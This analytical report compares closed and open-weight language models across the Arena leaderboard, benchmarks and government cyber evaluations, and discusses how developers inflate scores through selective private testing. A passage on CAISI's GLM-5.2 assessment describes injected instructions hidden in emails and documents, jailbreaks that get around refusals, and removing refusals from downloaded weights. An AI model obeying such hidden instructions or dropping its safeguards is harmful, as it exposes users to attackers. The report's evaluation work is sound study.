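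By November, Kimi K3 was both the best open-weight model and the best Chinese model, so it trailed the overall leader by the same 39 points in both comparisons. Alibaba's best closed model scored 1484±5, three points below K3, which is too small a difference to separate them. Voters therefore showed no clear preference for closed models over open-weight ones from Chinese developers. The gap was much wider among American models. The best American open-weight model, from Google, ranked 79th with 1452±7, 74 points behind the overall leader, which gives the leader an expected win rate of 60.5% against it.

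Several companies have both closed and open-weight models on the board, and their best entries differ in revealing ways.

| Developer | Best closed model | Best open-weight model | Which is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1485 | 1352 | Closed, by 133 points |
| Meta | 1511 | 1425 | Closed, by 86 points |
| Google | 1526 | 1452 | Closed, by 74 points |
| Alibaba | 1484 | 1441 | Closed, by 43 points |
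| Xiaomi | 1448 | 1480 | Open-weight, by 32 points |
| Tencent | 1395 | 1454 | Open-weight, by 59 points |

The three American companies in the table sell access to their best models and publish the weights of weaker ones. Xiaomi and Tencent have published their best models and sold access to weaker ones, at least among the models they have on Arena. The table shows what each company chose to publish, but the paired models differ in size and age, so it is little evidence of whether publishing weights makes a model better or worse.

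Meta's position has changed the most. In March, Stanford HAI listed Meta's best model at 1,335 points and noted that the company's results had been flat since early 2025. By November, Meta held third place with a closed model that scored 176 points higher on Arena's scale. That model helped widen the gap between closed and open-weight models, which Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 had almost closed in 2024.

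### Coding, vision and agent boards

The text board measures which answer people prefer in a chat. Arena's other boards cover different kinds of work, so the 39-point gap may not apply to them.

Coding appears in two places, one of which is the text board's category for software and IT services. On 22 November, that category contained 3.09 million of the board's 9.24 million votes. Gemini 4 Carbon leads it with 1,549 points, one more than the second-place model, compared with a seven-point lead on the text board as a whole. Arena calculates scores separately for each category, so this score does not show that Gemini 4 Carbon is better at software than at everything else.

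In Code Arena, by contrast, models build working web pages and applications. Since July 2026 it has included a leaderboard for complete applications, which tests planning and tool use as well as the finished page. Some of OpenAI's entries run in the company's own Codex harness, software that connects a model to files and commands. The ratings of these entries reflect both the model and the harness, so a user who downloads another model's weights would need to supply a comparable harness to compete with them.

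The vision board, where models answer questions about images, ranks a different set of models. According to its changelog, Arena added Z.ai's GLM-5.3 to the text, coding and agent boards in August, but added the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash to the vision board instead. Comparing the best closed and open-weight models on the vision board may therefore leave out some of the open-weight models that do best on text.

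Arena also treats votes differently from board to board. In July it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores for coding, vision, documents and search using only votes cast from July 1 onward. The changelog entry does not list the text board among those recalculated.

The agent board is the least comparable of all. It has existed only since June 2026, and Arena has already redefined two of its signals. Until the end of September, its steerability score measured only whether a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it, so a model that made no mistakes earned no credit. Arena now judges every turn it can because, it said, the newest frontier models need correcting less often and the old score did not reflect this advantage. In October it changed how it scores an agent's use of the command line, for a similar reason, and reported that many models had shifted. Most of the newest frontier models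 are closed, so a wider closed lead on this board after September could come partly from the new definitions. Scoring the same sessions both ways would show how much, and Arena has said that it will publish recalculated scores for earlier sessions.

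## Does the leaderboard itself favour closed models?

Arena's rules have helped large developers more than small ones. Most of the large developers sell closed models, so the rules have probably added to the closed lead. But the rules do not favour closed models as such. Meta has the most private tests on record, and it ran them just before releasing the open-weight Llama 4.

Most of the evidence comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), an audit of 243 public models from 42 developers, mainly between January 2024 and April 2025. It used records of about two million votes, most of which Arena had published. The researchers added 197,000 prompts that the developer Cohere had received through its API, and 5,800 contests collected from the site between January and March 2025. Only the contests collected from the site revealed unreleased models, because Arena removes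 those models' contests from the data it publishes. To find out who had made a codenamed model, the researchers asked the model, which usually works but can produce errors.

Eight of the thirteen authors worked at Cohere, which has open-weight models on Arena. They disclose this in the paper and say they began the study after noticing in November 2024 that Arena showed one of Cohere's models less often than closed ones.

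*LMArena* (Zhang, 2025), a profile published by an investment firm's research arm, reports that Arena raised $100 million in May 2025 and that its main customers include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, whose models it ranks. Arena also signed the July 2026 open letter in favour of open weights, so its interests do not all lie with closed developers.

### Private tests before release

A developer can submit several unreleased versions of a model to Arena under codenames. After visitors have voted, Arena gives the developer the ratings privately. The developer then decides which version to release, and the public never sees the other versions' scores.

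Singh and colleagues found 27 such versions from Meta and ten from Google in the first three months of 2025. Google's were mostly closed Gemini models, and only one was a version of its open-weight Gemma 3. Meta had another 16 on the vision leaderboard. Amazon was also among the heaviest users. The start-up Reka had one version, and academic laboratories had none. Cohere had four, all for the study's own experiments. The researchers concluded that Arena had told only some developers about the option.

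The company, then called LMArena, rejected this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that any developer could test as many versions as LMArena's system could handle, and that large laboratories submit more because they build more. By its count, which included vision models, it had helped Cohere, one of the critics, test nine unreleased models since January 2025. That was two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI, which are among the biggest closed developers.

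LMArena also denied having an unstated policy, saying its rules had been public since March 2024. Those rules (LMSYS, 2024) allow anonymous testing of unreleased models, but they describe the steps for a single model. In its reply, LMArena promised to "explicitly state" that developers may test several versions. A small developer who read the earlier rules could therefore have missed that option.

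### What picking the best score adds

Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good versions of a model. Each measured rating is the true rating plus a random error, because different people voted on different prompts. If the developer publishes the highest rating, it is choosing the version whose random error raised its score the most.

The largest of 27 random draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 2.0 standard deviations above the mean. A rating with a 95% interval of ±10 points has a standard error of 10 / 1.96, or 5.1 points, so luck raises the published rating by an average of about 2.0 × 5.1, or 10 points.

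| Equally good versions tested | Expected inflation, in standard errors | In points, if the interval is ±10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 8 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 10 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11 |

Testing 50 versions instead of 27 adds only about a point to the inflation. The number of votes matters more. A model with Arena's minimum of 1,000 votes has an interval of about ±22, and picking the best of 27 such ratings would inflate the chosen rating by about 22 points. The inflation shrinks after release because the new votes played no part in choosing the version. If a model collects 3,000 votes in testing and 9,000 afterwards, and all of them count equally, about a quarter of the inflation remains.

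Ten points is about a quarter of the 39-point closed lead of November 2026, but more than the closed lead in August 2024 (7 points) or February 2025 (5 points). In those two months, lucky selection alone could have determined whether a closed or an open-weight model came first.

The calculation assumes that the 27 versions are identical, but real versions differ. A developer near the end of a project usually has several candidates that do well on different tasks, and it can use votes to find the one Arena's visitors like best. Singh and colleagues simulated this and reported a gain of about 50 points from 20 versions, although a summary in the same paper gives about 100 points from only ten. The size of the gain depends on how much the versions differ. The best of 20 draws lies 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so a 50-point gain requires the versions' ratings to have a standard deviation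 of about 27 points.

LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen this spread and that nothing on Arena supported it. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena simulated identical submissions using its own data and called the effect negligible. In its reply, LMArena put the effect at about 11 points for 50 versions with 3,000 votes each, close to the figure in the table. That is small compared with the gain the researchers claimed, but not negligible when the best closed and open-weight models are five points apart.

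Arena also argues that one purpose of a benchmark is to help developers find their best model. The Decoder reported a similar defence, that it is good if testing helps models suit the preferences of millions of people. This is reasonable for someone choosing a chatbot, but less helpful for comparing closed and open-weight models, because a developer that tries 27 versions will usually beat an equally capable developer that tries one. The gap between their scores would then reflect how hard each had searched for an answer style that Arena's visitors like.

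Singh and colleagues also tried the method on the real site. They submitted the same Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different codenames. The two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena correctly replied that the confidence intervals overlapped. A 17-point difference is about one standard error at that number of votes. But a developer allowed to keep the higher score still benefits from the difference.

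The researchers then submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both serious candidates for release, which scored 1,097 and 1,059. If the errors are independent, the 38-point difference has a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 72 points, so the versions probably did differ, but the experiment could barely measure the difference.

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted *The Leaderboard Illusion* later in 2025. The conference's reviewers could not check the most important number, how much developers gained from private testing, because only Arena and the developers have the scores for the dropped versions.

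### The Llama 4 episode

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. The version of its Maverick model on Arena, labelled "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", had been customised by Meta to please human voters and was not the one people could download.

Users noticed within days. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, Arena said that Meta had not interpreted the policy as Arena expected and "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised. Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's contests so people could judge for themselves, added the downloadable version to the site, and promised to change its rules.

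Surge AI, which sells training data and evaluations to AI developers, later gave an example of the tuning's effect. When asked the time, the Arena version replied with several bulleted options, bold text and emojis, but no simple answer. Surge has a commercial reason to criticise free public votes, and one answer does not show how the model usually behaved.

The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist when Llama 4 was released, told the Financial Times that the model's results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. He was leaving Meta to found a start-up when he said this.

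In this case, tuning for votes made an open-weight model look stronger than it was. Anyone comparing open and closed models on Arena that week would have counted a model that nobody could download among the open ones.

### Who receives the votes and the prompts

Closed models received 54% to 70% of the contest data each month between January 2024 and March 2025. Singh and colleagues estimated the overall shares at 61.4% for closed models, 29.7% for open-weight models and 8.9% for models they classed as fully open source. OpenAI had 20.4% and Google 19.2%.

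LMArena disputed the researchers' figure of 8.8% for open models' share of the data and said the official share was 40.9%. Most of this disagreement is about the definition of "open", because the lower figure leaves out models such as Llama and Gemma, whose weights anyone can download. The researchers' two open categories total 38.6%, so closed models received about 60% of the data by either count.

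One cause is how often Arena shows each model. On their busiest days in early 2025, one OpenAI model and one Google model each appeared in up to 34% of contests. The highest figure was 22% for xAI, 17.9% for Meta and 3.3% for Reka. These are daily peaks, so they exaggerate the usual difference. LMArena said it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience.

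Appearing more often on Arena can help a developer by giving it more prompts to use in preparing its next model. It does not in itself raise the current model's rating, because it brings more losses as well as more wins, and Arena gives frequent matchups less weight. A developer that serves its own model through an API sees every prompt the site sends to it. If another company hosts the model, the developer may have to ask Arena for data and receive at most 20% of it. That rule is harder on open-weight developers who rely on other hosts, but some, such as Moonshot, run their own APIs.

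To estimate how much the prompts help in training, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a Cohere model with seven billion weights, varying only how much of the fine-tuning data came from Arena. Each copy then answered 500 difficult English prompts from ArenaHard, a fixed test that Arena's researchers had built from users' questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o compared each answer with one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

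| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on Arena data increased the model's win rate by 112%, while its general knowledge fell slightly. The gain came from learning to handle the kind of question asked on Arena.

LMArena replied that ArenaHard, a fixed test with an AI judge, is not Arena, and that the experiment is no evidence about human votes. That is too strong, since ArenaHard's rankings correlate closely with Arena's own (98.6%, according to the paper that introduced the test). But the experiment can't show how much a frontier model would gain from Arena's prompts, because the model tested was small and the researchers had not tuned it carefully. Developers with popular chat apps probably gain less from these prompts, because they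 already have many similar conversations of their own.

Visitors also repeat prompts, which makes old prompts more useful to developers. In Cohere's data, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025. Within a month, about a fifth of prompts were duplicates or near-duplicates. Even with Arena's limit on repeated prompts, a developer can learn what Arena's visitors tend to ask.

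### Models that disappear

By April 2025, Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models in the study, although its public list of retired models included only 47. Of the models it had dropped without notice, 64% were open-weight or open source.

Open models' 64% share of retired models overstates the imbalance, because there were many open models to begin with. Arena had retired 87.8% of open-weight models, 89% of open-source ones and 80% of closed ones. At those rates, open models would make up 64% of the retired group if they were about 62% of all models.

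Removing models from a leaderboard can distort its ratings if the questions change afterwards. In one simulation, Singh and colleagues gave four invented models different strengths on two types of task. Model B beat model D in 90% of contests on the first type but only 20% on the second. When D stayed throughout, its later wins made up for its early losses. When the researchers removed D halfway, just as the second type became common, B ended up rated too high and D too low. In another simulation with seven models, they limited which models could face each other, and the resulting ratings put four of them in the wrong order.

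The researchers chose these win rates to illustrate the problem, so they don't show how large it is on Arena. The problem doesn't always hurt open models, since a retired model that would have done badly on the newer questions keeps a rating that is too high. It also has little effect on the present gap, because the best open-weight models are still collecting votes.

### What Arena has changed

LMArena has since adopted some of the researchers' recommendations. Its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, revised in 2025, allows every developer to test several versions before release, and since 15 June that year it has kept a public list of retired models.

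In its reply, LMArena had also promised to mark a score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes, but only if the developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel. The rule that Arena introduced in September 2025 is broader, marking the score of any model that developers tested anonymously as "preliminary" until the model has "enough" new votes. Arena doesn't specify how many are enough.

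Another rule addresses what happened with Llama 4. If a developer wants a rating published before its model is generally available, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires written confirmation that the tested model is identical to the one the developer will release. Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if the two turn out to differ.

The researchers mainly asked Arena to publish the score of every version it tests and to limit the number of versions, for example to three at a time. Arena has done neither. Its policy sets no limit beyond the system's capacity and lets a developer withdraw a version during testing, so developers still have an incentive to submit many versions and release the best. The policy also gives developers conversation data from the tests. It guarantees only that 20% of contests will be between public models, so up to 80% could include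 an unreleased one.

### What voters like, and votes cast in bad faith

Style control raised the ranking of Llama 3.1 405B and lowered those of small closed models such as GPT-4o-mini, so part of the closed lead in the early ratings may have come from presentation. LMSYS (2024) described its four controls as a first version, and they do not cover everything that makes an answer look good.

A visitor may prefer an answer because it flatters them, by praising their question or agreeing with their opinion, and neither length nor bold text measures that. The study of emotional tone by Chen and colleagues comes closest to measuring flattery, but an answer can be cheerful without being flattering. Flattery would widen the closed lead only if closed models flattered more than open-weight ones. Any developer that trains on human preferences has a reason to let its model flatter, whether or not it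 publishes the weights.

Surge AI checked 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. It argues that visitors reward answers that look competent over answers that are correct. The 52% figure is hard to accept as typical, because Surge would disagree with about half of all decisive votes if visitors chose at random. Votes that bad would contain almost no information, and Arena could not separate strong models from weak ones as consistently as it does. The Berkeley students who checked facts in 2024 disagreed with 17% to 27% of votes, which suggests that visitors miss some errors but are right much more often than Surge's figure implies.

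People can also vote dishonestly. Singh and colleagues did not investigate this, but they cite several studies showing that a modest number of organised votes could move a model up the rankings. They add that Arena tells developers when testing starts and under which codename, which could make cheating easier. Arena limits votes from each internet address and screens for bots. The studies show that manipulation is possible, but not that any developer has done it. Both closed and open-weight developers would gain from a higher rank.

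### How much of the closed lead could this explain?

None of these effects explains the 174-point lead of May 2023. Arena had only just opened, so developers had no Arena data to learn from, and 174 points is far more than lucky selection can produce.

The 39-point lead over Kimi K3 in November 2026 is much smaller. If Google chose its first-placed model, with an interval of ±10, from 27 equally good versions and every vote came from the testing period, the model's rating would be about 10 points too high. The true lead would then be 29 points, lowering its expected win rate against K3 from 55.6% to 54.2%. Google's second-placed model had a narrower interval of ±5, so the same assumptions would remove only about five points from its 35-point lead. Both reductions are on the high side because they ignore votes cast after testing and assume that Moonshot did no selecting of its own.

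If a model's rating is high largely because of lucky selection, it should fall as new votes arrive. Claude Opus 4.6 still had its February rating in November, 16 points above K3. The first version of GPT-4 also stayed within about a point of its February rating, so the scale itself had hardly moved. Lucky selection therefore probably doesn't explain Claude's lead.

Tuning for Arena could matter more. The two versions of Cohere's model were 38 points apart, almost exactly the size of the closed lead in November, so a developer that works harder to please Arena's voters could plausibly gain that much. Unlike luck, this advantage would not fade with fresh votes, because voters do prefer the tuned model. Outsiders cannot measure how much the closed leaders have gained this way without the scores of the versions those developers rejected.

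However, access to votes and data has not guaranteed a high rank. OpenAI received the largest share of data in the study, yet by November 2026 its best model was level with K3. Meta privately tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4, and its results on Arena then stayed flat for about a year. Open-weight developers may also test privately.

Lucky selection probably accounts for less than a quarter of the present lead. Tuning could account for much of the rest, though nobody has shown that it does. If it does, closed models should have a smaller advantage on tests that do not depend on human votes.

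## Do tests that do not use human votes show the same gap?

Closed models also lead on benchmarks, which give every model the same tasks, such as repairing a program or solving a mathematics problem, and check whether it succeeded. In most measurements from 2026, the lead is between three and eight months. Because benchmarks don't depend on anyone's preference, the closed lead can't come only from developers tuning their models to please Arena's voters. But benchmarks have their own distortions, and the estimated lead depends heavily on how researchers calculate it.

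### How scores become months

Researchers measure the gap by taking the best open-weight model's score and finding when closed models were at that level. The counting rule can change the result considerably.

| Model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Closed A | 1 January | 140 |
| Closed B | 1 April | 145 |
| Closed C | 1 July | 150 |
| Closed D | 1 September | 155 |
| Open-weight X | 1 October | 146 |

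X scores just above B, so it is six months behind counting from B's release, or three months counting from 30 June, the last day before C replaced B as the best closed model. If the tests are too imprecise to tell X's 146 from C's 150, X has arguably caught up with C as well. C was the best closed model until the end of August, so the lag would then be one month. X trails D by nine points however the lag is counted.

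### Epoch AI's estimates of three and four months

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). GPT-5 scores 150 and the first GPT-4 about 126. From January 2023 to October 2025, the best open-weight models trailed by an average of 3.5 months (which Epoch AI reports as three months) and about 7 points. Both averages are uncertain, with 90% intervals of 1.1 to 5.3 months and 0 to 14 points.

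The gap also varied a lot over time. In the summer of 2024, Llama 3.1 405B scored the same as the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September. The closed models' lead on Arena fell to seven points that summer, so the gap had almost disappeared in both human votes and benchmarks.

For 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months and a gap of 8 points (90% interval: 7 to 11). It describes this as slightly larger than before. But four months is well within the earlier interval, and Epoch AI changed its method between estimates, so the two estimates are weak evidence that the lag has grown.

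The lag for 2026 is shorter than the 6.4 months it would take the best ECI score to rise 8 points at its recent pace of about 15 points a year. This is because of how Epoch AI decides that an open-weight model has caught up. It resamples its benchmark results at random, so that some appear twice and others not at all, then recalculates every model's score, and repeats this process many times. An open-weight model counts as level with an older closed one if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations, so it could be behind in 950 out of 1,000 and still count as having caught up.

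The 8-point gap includes no such allowance, because it is the average difference between the best open-weight and closed scores on each day. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months, close to the 6.4 months implied by the 8-point gap. An open-weight model has therefore plausibly caught up after four months, but six months is a better estimate of when it probably has.

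Epoch AI made a similar allowance in its earlier estimate. It counted DeepSeek-V2 as having caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, although DeepSeek-V2 scored 125 points and GPT-4 scored 126.

### Hacking tests by the UK's AI Security Institute

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can attack computer systems. In July 2026 it published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with earlier closed models.

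AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software flaws and breaking encryption. The easiest 18 suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest eight usually require more than ten years in the field. AISI also used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish without help. One of them, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it.

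| Open-weight model | Short tasks | "The Last Ones" |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6, 4 months older | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5, almost 7 months older |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

AISI concluded that the two models trailed by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The new estimate slightly understates DeepSeek's lag on "The Last Ones", where V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that was not at the frontier, so it trailed by more than seven months. AISI gives cyber ranges like this one less weight because it has few of them and cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long task.

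The open-weight models were much cheaper. At the developers' list prices, a 100-million-token attempt at a range cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in each pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro $0.28. For the price of one attempt at a range with Opus, V4-Pro could make about 70. The extra attempts would help if success depended partly on luck, but not if V4-Pro stalls at the same step every time.

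AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from these results. It also says it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it did not adapt its setup to get the most out of them. AISI's earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report* cited outside data that put the gap in general capability at four to eight months.

Whether the cyber lag has kept shrinking is unclear. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used a separate Epoch index of hacking ability and placed the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. Because the tests differ, this result doesn't show that the lag has grown since July.

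A lag also compares an open model with an older closed one, so it doesn't show how far closed models have advanced since. GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from February, but two closed models released in April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had since made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot published its weights. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), they reported that K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models.

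### The American assessment of GLM-5.2

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model similar in overall capability to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and similar in cyber capability to Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The cyber result agrees with AISI's.

CAISI is part of the US government, which has accused Chinese companies of improper distillation and hinted at banning their models, so it may have an interest in finding a large gap. British results on hacking agree with CAISI's, which makes CAISI's findings easier to trust. CAISI also downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own servers, then checked the setup by reproducing some of Z.ai's published scores.

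The size of the gap depends on the test. The table gives scores in per cent and includes GPT-5.5 as a closed model that the public can use.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (turning software flaws into attacks) | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
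| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 75.3 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science questions) | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | 98.6 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

The three models score almost the same on the school mathematics and science questions because they all get nearly everything right, so these questions can't show which model is strongest. The scores also depend on the setup. GLM-5.2 did 5% to 10% worse on the mathematics tests without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied.

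CAISI also tested agent security, which is how well a model resists instructions that an attacker hides in an email, calendar entry or document. Publicly known attacks never succeeded against GLM-5.2. When CAISI used software to develop new attacks against each model, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American models.

GLM-5.2's safeguards were uneven. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI added a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around refusals). But it never refused any of ten tasks that required building a working attack step by step. It answered fewer sensitive biology questions than other Chinese models, though far more than the American ones. CAISI considers these results a minimum estimate of how easily people could misuse the model, since anyone with the weights can also remove the refusals.

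### The Artificial Analysis ranking

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes an Intelligence Index that currently combines nine benchmarks, including tests of programming, office automation and science, according to its *Comparison of Models*. In October 2026 the eight highest-ranked models were all closed. In late November a closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, still led at its maximum setting, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. At a less expensive setting, it tied with other leading models at 62 points.

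The gap had narrowed from nine points to six earlier in the year. When Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.0 of the index, GPT-5.2 led GLM-4.7, then the best open-weight model, by 51 to 42, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. By the end of April, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) listed GPT-5.5 at 60 and two open-weight models, Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro, at 54.

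Comparisons over longer periods are harder because Artificial Analysis changes the tests. Version 4.0 replaced three benchmarks that the best models had largely mastered. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that using one fixed set of benchmarks for every year would also be a mistake, since each benchmark suits the models of a particular period. Every 2026 model may get full marks on a test that separated the models of 2024, which would make the gap seem to vanish. A test written for today's models may be so hard that all the older ones score close to zero.

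The choice of benchmarks can determine whether the lag appears to shrink. In June 2026 Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, measured the lag on the Artificial Analysis index and found that it had been falling since the summer of 2024. A straight line through the results reached zero on 3 December 2026. But when he calculated the lag on 18 separate benchmarks and averaged the results, the average stayed almost flat at just under five months.

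On 3 December, Sebastian Raschka, who writes books on building language models, published his own measurements. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), he put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Three months would still be short compared with most other estimates.

### Developers' own scores

Developers usually report a smaller gap than independent testers find. By DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro was about as capable as closed models released two months earlier, but CAISI found it similar to GPT-5, which was eight months old. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI measured it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

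One possible cause is tuning, which here means training a model on problems that resemble a public benchmark. This raises the score more than the model's general ability. PortBench is private, so developers can't tune for it. Epoch AI says that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, plausibly because developers of open-weight models tune harder for public ones. If so, Epoch AI's estimates of the lag are too short.

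CAISI's results fit that explanation but don't prove it. V4 Pro scored 44% on PortBench against 78% for GPT-5.5, while the two were level on one of the public mathematics tests. But that test was too easy to separate them, whatever their developers had trained on. V4 Pro also trailed on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public, with an estimated 32% against 71% for GPT-5.5, so whether a test is public can't be the whole explanation. DeepSeek may simply have reported the benchmarks on which its model did well, whereas CAISI committed to its list before it saw the results.

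On the day Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that the model might rival the best American systems. But a week later, the British and American institutes found it well behind on hacking. On other work, its position varied with the test. It ranked third on SWE-bench Verified but tenth on the Vals Index, which has more practical agent tasks, according to an analysis by the research firm RedMonk summarised in @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*.

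### Closed models the public cannot use

Epoch AI says its estimates of the gap may also be too small because developers of closed models may hold back their best models for safety or commercial reasons. It can score only models with enough public benchmark results. Its table lists Google's AI Co-Mathematician, from May 2026, as unreleased and without a score.

Leaving out the restricted model narrows the gap more on some skills than on others. When CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2, the public could use GPT-5.5, but Mythos Preview was not generally available. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 was 36 percentage points behind Mythos Preview and 19 behind GPT-5.5, so leaving out Mythos Preview would cut the gap by almost half. On PortBench, it would cut the gap only from 38 points to 36. It would make no difference on the hacking puzzles, where GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview.

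Delays in releasing closed models also shorten the measured lag. Suppose a company finishes a closed model in January and releases it in April, and an open-weight model matches it in August. The measured lag is four months, although the closed developer reached that level seven months earlier. Developers of open-weight models may also wait before publishing the weights, which lengthens the measured lag. Moonshot took 11 days with Kimi K3, but Meta took 96 with Llama 3.1, and RedMonk found that these delays have been getting longer overall, according to @IT. Closed developers seldom say how long they have had a model, so outsiders cannot correct the measured lag.

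CAISI measured the closed models' hacking ability with their system-level safeguards switched off. The public versions block some hacking requests, so a paying customer would see a smaller gap between closed and open models on these tasks than CAISI did.

### Why votes and benchmarks disagree

The closed lead looks much larger in CAISI's results than on Arena, even though the two use similar scales. CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the test results. A model whose ability is 400 points above a task's difficulty has ten-to-one odds of solving it, the same odds that a 400-point lead over another model gives on Arena. In May 2026 CAISI gave GPT-5.5 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800. By that formula, GPT-5.5 would solve 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. On Arena, the closed leader of November 2026 would get only 56% of the votes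 against Kimi K3.

Both kinds of result can be correct, because many of the things people ask a chatbot are easy for open and closed models alike. As an invented example, suppose an open-weight model and a closed one do equally well on 80% of Arena's prompts and split those votes evenly, while voters prefer the closed model 80% of the time on the rest. The closed model's total share is then 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 80%, or 56%, so a large advantage on hard prompts becomes a small one in the overall vote. A benchmark of hard tasks leaves out most of the prompts on which the models are equal.

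Long tasks widen the gap further because errors accumulate. UK AISI and CAISI reported that K3 completed all 32 steps of "The Last Ones" in one attempt out of ten, while the best closed model did so in seven out of ten. If every step were equally hard, those results would correspond to a success rate of about 93% per step for K3 and 99% for the closed model. Few people would notice that difference in a single answer. Real steps vary in difficulty, but small differences in reliability still add up in any long job where one mistake can ruin the result.

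Measured in time, however, K3 is further behind in Arena's votes than on most benchmarks. On the November board it still trailed Claude Opus 4.6, the leader in February, by more than the error in their ratings. Counting the lag as Epoch AI does would put K3 at least eight and a half months behind. Ratings at the top of Arena have risen slowly, and the November leader was only 23 points above Opus 4.6, so a small rating gap corresponds to a long lag.

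Voters also care about things that benchmarks don't measure. OpenAI's best model was level with K3 on Arena in mid-November. Later that month, OpenAI released Astra 6.2, whose top benchmark scores were similar to those of Anthropic's best models. Yet thezvi reported that most user feedback was negative, and that the model was very good at extremely hard problems but poor at working out what the user wanted.

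## Why do closed models stay ahead, and why do open ones stay close?

The developers with the most computing power are mostly American, and most of them keep their best models closed. This probably explains most of the closed lead. There is little sign that publishing a model's weights makes it worse. Open-weight developers stay within months of the frontier because methods spread quickly, training gets cheaper, and they can train on closed models' answers, sometimes in breach of the provider's terms.

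### Computing power, revenue and users

Developers first pretrain a frontier model on a huge body of text, which gives the model its basic abilities and takes a lot of computing power. Post-training then improves its performance on particular tasks. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), expects limits on computing power to hurt mainly the large pretraining runs behind flagship models.

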